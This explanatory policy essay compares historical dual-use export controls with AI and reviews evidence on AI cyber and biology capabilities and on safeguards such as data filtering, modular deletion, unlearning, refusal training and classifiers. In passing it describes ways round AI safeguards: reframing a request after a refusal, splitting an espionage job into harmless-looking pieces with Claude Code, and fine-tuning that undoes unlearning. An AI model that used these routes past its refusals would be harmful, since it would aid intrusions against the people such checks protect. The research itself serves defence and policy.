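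*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains how Logjam works. A browser contacts a website and offers normal encryption. An attacker between them alters the message to request the export version. The server replies with a signed 512-bit number, but the signature doesn't show which version the server is using, so the browser accepts the number as normal. The attacker then solves the mathematical problem that protects the key and can read or change everything that follows.

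Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. The researchers spent about a week preparing for each of the two most common primes, after which a typical connection took 70 seconds to break. In March 2015 they scanned 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4% still supported this export option. The scan measured how many sites were open to attack, which may be very different from how many were attacked. Export rules do not account for all the weakness the researchers found. They estimated that a well-funded state could also break the 1,024-bit version, which was then in normal use.

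Encryption is the closest of these cases to AI because both are software, which people can copy in seconds and sell to almost anyone. The export ciphers are a reason for caution about weakening a product for one group when everyone's systems have to work together. The provider of a hosted model can at least withdraw an old version from every customer at once, whereas nobody could recall the export ciphers from other people's servers.

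However, AI models have no good equivalent of key length. The dangers also differ. Officials feared that strong encryption would keep them from reading an enemy's messages, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help someone break into a hospital's computers. The eventual success of liberal encryption rules is therefore weak evidence that liberal rules would suit AI.

### GPS and the blurred civilian signal

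Military and civilian uses of the Global Positioning System (GPS) could be separated more cleanly, because one operator controlled the whole service. The US Defense Department built GPS for the armed forces and gave civilians a separate, open signal. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the department added errors to the civilian signal. A civilian receiver could usually determine its horizontal position to within about 100 metres, while military receivers used keys to remove the errors.

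The arrangement failed in its first big military test, the Gulf War of 1990–91. American forces didn't have enough military GPS receivers, so many soldiers carried civilian ones, and the Defense Department turned off the errors it had been adding to the civilian signal.

Civilians learned to remove the errors deliberately added to the civilian GPS signal. Receivers in the same area have nearly the same error, so a station that knows its exact location can measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for shipping, with an accuracy of about 10 metres or better, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part was paying to add.

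Clinton ended the policy of degrading civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved to roughly 10 to 20 metres overnight. He said the military could now deny the signal to an enemy in a particular region, so it no longer had to degrade the service worldwide. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal.

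A company hosting an AI model has much the same central control as the GPS operator had. It can serve a weaker model to the public and a stronger one to selected partners, and it can change this arrangement the next day. But the operator only had to adjust accuracy. An error of 100 metres was a nuisance in a city and hardly mattered in mid-ocean, but it could make a guided bomb miss. AI developers have no equally simple setting that makes a model bad at finding flaws in a hospital's software while keeping it good at repairing that software. They also can't apply a restriction only on a battlefield, since an intruder can work from anywhere.

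### Satellites under arms rules

The United States loosened its export controls on commercial satellites, then tightened them again. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's export control list. That February, a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after lift-off with an American-built Intelsat satellite aboard. American engineers took part in a review of the failure, and critics in Congress argued that their advice could help China build better missiles. Congress ordered satellites back onto the stricter Munitions List from 15 March 1999.

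Congress was more worried about the transfer of engineering advice about rockets than about the satellites themselves. But it responded by requiring American arms licenses for foreign sales of satellites and their parts, even to friendly countries that had no connection with Chinese launches. The European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites without American-controlled components, and Chinese rockets could launch these satellites without the US government's permission.

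American manufacturers blamed the rules for their falling share of the world market, but demand for communications satellites also collapsed after the telecoms boom ended, and European makers were improving anyway. The rules very probably reduced American companies' sales, but the size of the loss is still in dispute, and the fall in market share can't be used to measure it.

Congress passed a law in January 2013 that allowed looser controls, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce list. Satellites with certain sensitive features stayed under arms rules. For one class of imaging satellite, the threshold was a telescope aperture of 35 centimetres, which officials raised to 50 centimetres in 2017. Exports to China remained almost entirely prohibited.

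The satellite episode shows the risk of controlling a whole class of product when foreign customers can buy something similar elsewhere. AI carries the same risk because open-weight models follow closely behind the leading closed ones. The solution for satellites is harder to apply to AI. Officials could return most satellites to civilian rules because they could list the features that worried them, some of which were simple physical dimensions. They also dealt with only a few dozen large sales a year, each to a known customer, while a popular AI model may have millions of accounts.

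### Uranium and a line that inspectors can measure

Nuclear fuel shows that a dual-use technology can be hard to separate and still have a usable dividing line. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, which is why Vaynman and Volpe grade nuclear technology as low on distinguishability. But the products differ in their concentration of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors use fuel with 3–5%, and weapons designers generally want around 90%. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched.

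Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is by taking a sample. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could therefore leave enrichment legal, provided that countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check their nuclear activities. Vaynman and Volpe stress that the inspections were tolerable as well as informative. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use them for industrial espionage, but only on nuclear technology. The officials also saw some advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

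The number has limits. Enriching uranium for a power station takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon, so a lawful stockpile can make it faster to produce weapons material illegally. The number also gives no information about enrichment at secret plants.

Regulators can measure some properties of AI models, such as the amount of computation used in training and scores on tests of cyber skills. Training computation is an imperfect guide to capability because a later model may do more with less. Test scores are closer to what worries governments, but they do not separate civilian users from hostile ones. Enrichment works as a dividing line for uranium because hardly any civilian customer needs uranium enriched to 90%, whereas a hospital's programmer and an intruder both want the model with the highest score.

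## Why dangerous and valuable skills arise together in AI models

The hospital's programmer and the intruder want the same model because much the same training makes a model good at both jobs. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. The developer then has the model practise tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes automatic checks, and reinforces whatever worked. None of this has to involve hacking, but it makes the model better at reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program will do with a strange input, and sticking to a plan through hours of failed attempts. Finding security flaws takes the same three abilities, because most flaws are mistakes in ordinary code.

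### Finding a flaw is mostly debugging

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers used the model to look for unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to check, and added debugging code when useful. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described the bug and demonstrated that it worked. Apart from the demonstration, this is how programmers track down any bug.

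One of the bugs had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start, which was normally harmless. But an attacker could pick a start so far from the real data that a 32-bit subtraction overflowed, and the system then treated one number as both below one limit and above another. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the one it had just deleted, and crashed. Repairing the bug requires the same reasoning as using it to crash other people's machines. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

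Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, is a further skill that overlaps less with everyday programming. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. So for a while Anthropic had a commercially valuable model that was good at fixing flaws but poor at exploiting them, but that combination lasted only until the next big improvement.

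Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic's system card, the main safety document for the model, reports a large jump over Opus 4.6 on many general benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

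The claim is still Anthropic's account of its own training. A model "not explicitly trained" in these skills could still have learned from plenty of security writing in its training text, and from practice tasks that happened to involve security bugs. A proper test would compare two otherwise identical models, one with the general coding gains and one without, which would be very expensive at this scale. The claim is plausible, and Anthropic is in the best position to know, but it doesn't rule out that a developer could have kept the coding gains and avoided the exploits.

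Exploits are also useful to defenders. A working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, so security teams spend less time investigating false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, suggests that this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Two companies that tried the model, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that it could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. A model that could find bugs but not exploit them would be safer and still worth buying, but it would be less useful to security teams.

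### How big the jump was

Epoch AI examined separately how well models find flaws and how well they exploit them, and reached a clear conclusion only about exploits. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks was explicitly about defence, so the index can't show how much defensive value came with the offensive skill.

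The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded flaws rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws and that earlier models already were too.

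### A network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. In April it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported at the time that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

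By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and it has separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no passwords for the network. Its goal was to recover the stored credential of the research section's main administrator, and it received no further guidance.

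| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. During their runs, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. Companies want much the same behaviour when they pay for a model to work on a hard engineering problem overnight.

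Zorz lists the limits that AISI put on the result, and several are serious:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder and responding.
- One of Windows' own defences, which includes a feature for protecting credentials, was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
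- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A wrongly configured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment. Some of these differences would make a real company harder to attack and others easier. The router mistake is the most problematic because it gave the models a better start than AISI intended. It probably can't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. The result suggests that these models can break into a well-built network that nobody is watching. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

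Other tests also found a sharp improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "elite" tier. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, according to Fortune (2026). In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

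### Do general and hazardous scores rise together?

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' general ability with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. For biology, hazardous knowledge had a correlation of 87.5% with general ability and 91.1% with the computing power used in training. (The study reports both correlations as negative because it gave lower scores for more hazardous knowledge.) The correlations for chemistry and cybersecurity were also strong.

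Models that know more in general also tend to know more about dangerous subjects. This correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of knowledge are entangled, because two abilities can improve together without depending on each other. For example, a model that learns from more text will probably know more about both French cooking and virology, but a developer might still be able to remove its knowledge of virology without reducing its knowledge of cooking.

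Multiple-choice tests also measure only a small part of what an attacker needs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions from the same benchmark, cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. *FUSE* (2026) sorts 3,773 biology and chemistry questions by how specific they are to misuse and finds that most are general science. Models scored as much as 16.8 percentage points lower on one of the narrower subsets than on the full set. *FUSE* concludes that unless testers separate the two kinds of question, a model's general scientific proficiency makes its operational knowledge of hazards look greater than it is.

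### Biology and the laboratory

An intruder can carry out an entire cyberattack on a computer, where the model can also act. Someone trying to make a virus, by contrast, has to keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes of liquid and notice when a culture looks wrong. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

The largest public trial of whether AI helps with this work ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,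 with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling results across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. People with AI did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

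The trial used mid-2025 models, more than a year older than the ones that broke into AISI's network. It is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not turn novices into virologists in 2025. It can't establish an upper limit on how much the models of late 2026 could help novices, and it is even weaker evidence about how much they could help people who already have some training.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and find that AI mostly helps with digital tasks rather than physical ones. In one 2026 study of biosecurity-relevant computer tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But according to a dissenting analysis they cite, researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering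 a live virus from purchased DNA. Automation could also lower the barrier. In three laboratory experiments, a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts that an OpenAI model wrote. However, Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with experimental confirmation.

Dangerous and valuable skills are less tightly linked in biology than in cybersecurity. Help with a failed cell culture is as useful to a vaccine researcher as to a would-be attacker, and no developer could remove it without hurting medicine. But some of the hazardous knowledge concerns particular pathogens that few paying customers ask about, so a developer can target it more narrowly than any dangerous skill in cybersecurity.

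### The case that frontier models are the wrong focus

All of this assumes that the most capable general models are the ones to worry about. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy mistakenly focuses on them. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that restricting computing power is enough to prevent misuse. Officials like to use computing power as a measure because they can count chips and inspect data centres, whereas intentions and battlefield uses are hard to observe.

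Gupta and Reddie reply that armies can get what they need from small systems built for one task. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of weights, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These run on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as one of Nvidia's high-end data-centre chips. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule that covers only frontier models would miss both the Ukrainian models and this dataset.

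Chan and colleagues describe another example, from biology. Researchers took a model that companies might use to discover drugs and made it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. The same knowledge of toxicity served both purposes, so dangerous and valuable skills can be just as hard to separate in a specialised tool as in a general one.

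The 2026 cyber results don't refute any of this, but they make "mirage" the wrong word for the frontier risk. A small drone-vision model can't break into AISI's network, and neither could GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong general model from the same company as the two that succeeded. Being at the frontier mattered a great deal, at least for long autonomous attacks. Gupta and Reddie's own definition of weaponisation also supports this, because it covers a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm as well as its deliberate use. They give the generation of exploits for unknown flaws as an example, whatever the developer intended, so Mythos Preview meets their definition.

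Their criticism is a stronger argument against using computing power as a measure than against being concerned about frontier models. The small systems they describe have fairly obvious military purposes, so a government can more easily write separate rules for them.

### Targeting and personal data

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected how armies already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets. Their examples include Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, targeting systems used in the war in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models but argue that the systems set a precedent for relying on error-prone predictions where a mistake can kill civilians. Defence contractors have since proposed similar uses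 for commercial models.

Personal data links commercial AI to military and intelligence uses. Companies train general models on text and images that include details about ordinary people, and they collect much of this kind of information to target advertising or answer searches. An intelligence service could use the same details to identify or track someone. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, and say it may be necessary to separate military AI systems from commercial models entirely. They also warn that an army that builds on a commercial model takes on its weaknesses, since an adversary can study the public version for ways to attack the military one.

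Khlaaf and colleagues applied the word "hypothetical" to the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and the laboratory trial gives their scepticism some support. The word no longer fits cyber risk. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data also looks much weaker now that AISI has watched two models devise new techniques on an unfamiliar network. Their main complaint still holds, because neither AISI's cyber range nor the biology trial measured whether a model helps someone find a person or select a target. A developer could pass every test described here and still sell a very good surveillance tool.

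In this case, a developer could leave much personal data out of training without making the model worse at programming, so the obstacle to separation is more about cost and willingness than about shared skills. But a model with no personal data in its weights could still analyse whatever files an intelligence service gave it.

### Capability from outside the model

That last possibility is an example of a wider problem. *Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways a user can get more from a model than its training alone provides.

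The user can spend more computing power on each answer, for instance by having the model make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a small open-weight model from the Qwen family performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. The user can also build a better system around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover an unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once someone has designed such a system, others can copy the design freely.

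The third source is something the developer lacks, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws, government expertise or special hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation would have. However, they admit that secrecy makes the effect of classified material very hard to estimate.

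In science, equipment can matter as much as data. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines can already automate the individual parts of research and that the remaining difficulty is joining them together. His robot scientist Adam, from the 2000s, made new discoveries about yeast by forming hypotheses and running experiments with its own laboratory robotics. A language model without a laboratory could have proposed the experiments but not carried them out.

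The underlying model still matters. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing and safeguarding models will remain necessary, and they note that elaborate systems can gain more from a strong model than from a weak one. But tests before release cover only the tools and budget the developer thought to try. AISI said that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved its results. An intelligence agency with a private stock of unknown flaws could go further, and the developer could not test for that without seeing the stock.

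## Removing or blocking dangerous capabilities inside a model

A developer can try to keep a model from having a dangerous ability by filtering hazardous text out of the training data, confining what the model learns from that text to parts of the network that can later be deleted, or removing the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. If the ability remains, the developer can limit what users get from it by training the model to refuse certain requests or by putting a classifier safeguard around the model.

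### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents about biology relevant to weapons.

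The filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two. A small language model then checked the rest and kept those about ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents passed the blocklist, so the second stage took less than 1% of the computation used in training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training.

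To measure hazardous knowledge, the team used biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, leaving out those that other models could guess from the answers alone. Choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored near chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

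O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of text. The filtered models remained resistant through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get, because even the benchmark's fairly harmless datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

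Filtering did not stop the models from using information that somebody gave them. Filtered models answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what its developer left out of the training data. Adding "circuit breaking", later training that scrambles how a model processes hazardous text, countered this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A provider hosting a filtered model could benefit from this weakness by connecting the missing documents for trusted users only.

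Anthropic published its own experiment the same month and found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on questions about such hazards was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the knowledge the test could measure, with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of the subject to begin with, and the result may not carry over to a frontier model that has far more.

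Choosing the filter was also difficult. The classifier that did best on the researchers' test documents slightly raised the harmful score when they added it as a second filtering stage. They suspect that the test documents, which were synthetic, did not resemble real training text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless article can contain a few hazardous sentences. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance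 on two medical exams. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at more distant subjects.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It combined filtering medical documents out of the training data with a second step. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a model of about a billion parameters level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much text, but still only the equivalent of about 20 novels.

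Developers disclose little about how much filtering they do. OpenAI says in the model card for its open-weight model that it filtered out harmful data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the big companies could certainly do this kind of work but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

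### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wanted to offer virology help to a vaccine laboratory would have to train a second model. Filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

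Shilov and colleagues tried to train a model on hazardous text and still remove the text's effects. They reserved a small share of the network for one subject. Text they had labelled as being on that subject could change only the reserved part, and the rest of the network learned to work without that part. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. In a smaller trial with two languages, text they had deliberately left unlabelled still mostly changed the reserved part, so the method can tolerate some labelling mistakes.

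Researchers used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, which slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the removed knowledge. Strict filtering of the training data made the knowledge equally hard to restore, but only by also discarding articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

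Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added small modules to every layer of a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. At 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and a little fine-tuning restored only slightly more of the lost capability than it did in a model trained without that subject's data.

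The modules had a clear advantage over filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Deleting a module set the model back to where an ordinary model stood after 60% of its training. Filtering set it back only to the 85% point, because the unlabelled hazardous text had gone into the general training data.

The cybersecurity result is weak evidence that removing the module makes a model worse at finding software flaws. The module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted more papers. A model without the module might predict them badly and still be good at finding flaws, since its general training included a large collection of code. Roland and colleagues also caution that bigger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though they lag further behind a full model of their own size. The largest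 model they tested had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Unlearning after training

A developer with a finished model may prefer to remove knowledge from it directly rather than pay for another training run. Shankar explains in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) that this is difficult because knowledge is distributed and entangled across the parameters, with no identifiable unit to remove.

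One standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that hazardous text produces nearly random activity inside the network, while other text produces much the same activity as before. In tests right after this training, the model seems to have lost its hazardous knowledge. The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to perform as well as an untreated one.

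| Experiment | Subject removed | After RMU | After filtering | After the researchers' own method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Biology | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

The two experiments used different data and attacks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, and it added very little. Roland and colleagues tried a different unlearning method, and fine-tuning mostly reversed that one too.

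*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports an unlearning method that greatly lowered scores on offensive cybersecurity questions with minimal effect on general knowledge or harmless computing questions. These were multiple-choice questions, however, and a model could stop answering them correctly and still be able to read code.

The ease of reversing unlearning matters most for open-weight models. Customers of a hosted model can't normally retrain it as they like, so unlearning might add some protection there with little downside.

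### Why biology looks easier to remove than cyber skill

Filtering worked less well in earlier attempts to stop models producing toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so deleting examples of it achieves less. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of documents.

They did not test cyber skill, but the same reasoning suggests that it would be a poor candidate for removal. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found resulted from a missing check and an arithmetic overflow. Even if a developer deleted every security article from the training data, the model would still learn about overflows from ordinary programming lessons and practice at repairing code, which the developer could not remove without ruining the product.

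Capabilities also overlap in biology. Removing medicine made Rathi and Radford's models slightly worse at biology, and Glarou and Jaggi's largest model lost more of its biology capability than filtering alone would have removed. The loss might be smaller with a filter aimed at weapons, which is narrower than one aimed at all of medicine, but it would fall on the researchers who work closest to the hazard.

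### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with a written policy. The developer collects examples of requests that the policy forbids, some written by people and some generated by models, and trains the model to decline them. The knowledge stays in the weights, and users can sometimes reach it by getting around the training.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to search cloud storage for credentials, download them and erase the logs. All three refused, but then complied when a request for the same actions had a different opening. The outcome depended on how the user introduced the task, which an attacker can choose.

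Their framework, from February 2026, therefore ignores what users say about their purpose and rates the content of a request on five dimensions:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is how much harm the attack could do, assuming the user means harm.
- Technical complexity is how much expertise the answer would supply.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
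- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest people ask for such a thing.

Suppose a user asks a model to scan a private codebase. Finding syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, finding common security vulnerabilities contributes minimally, and writing an exploit for each vulnerability contributes meaningfully. If the model must also find targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, it is carrying out nearly the whole attack. A rule that blocks the topic of vulnerabilities would treat the last three requests alike.

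The dimensions can also distinguish requests that existing lists of attack techniques group together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program run automatically, one when a user logs into Windows and the other when a Cisco network device starts. Three standard frameworks classify them identically, but the Cisco request is rarer, harder and riskier. Administrators often do the Windows task, which needs little expertise, and antivirus software would probably notice any abuse.

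Providers still have to decide which ratings justify a refusal. A very cautious provider could answer only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while others could weigh all five dimensions and accept more risk. In the study, experts rated each request by hand and sometimes disagreed, so a provider would first have to automate the ratings. The framework also rates each request separately, and an attacker can divide a job into pieces that each look harmless, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code.

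The framework does not separate the hospital's programmer from the intruder, because their identical requests get identical ratings. It does offer a reason to give both of them the list of flaws but not an exploit. Security teams would then lose help with writing exploits, which they also use.

### One model sold as two products

A classifier safeguard is separate from the model it protects, so a developer can adjust or remove it without retraining. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic used this separation to release the same underlying model as two products (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that cover several areas, and gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted.

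When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The announcement names these areas:

- In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover writing exploits and also wider offensive work, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
- In biology and chemistry, they cover most requests, including those with no connection to weapons.
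- They also cover distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

*Behold Mythos!*, which summarises the model's system card, adds requests about building cutting-edge AI. It also mentions a setting that refuses flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8.

The biology rule is surprisingly broad, given how well narrow filtering worked in small models. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, and beat specialised protein models without any explicit training for the task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus. This ability looks more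 like cyber skill than like knowledge of one pathogen. Dangerous biology may become harder to separate from useful biology as models move from recalling facts to doing research.

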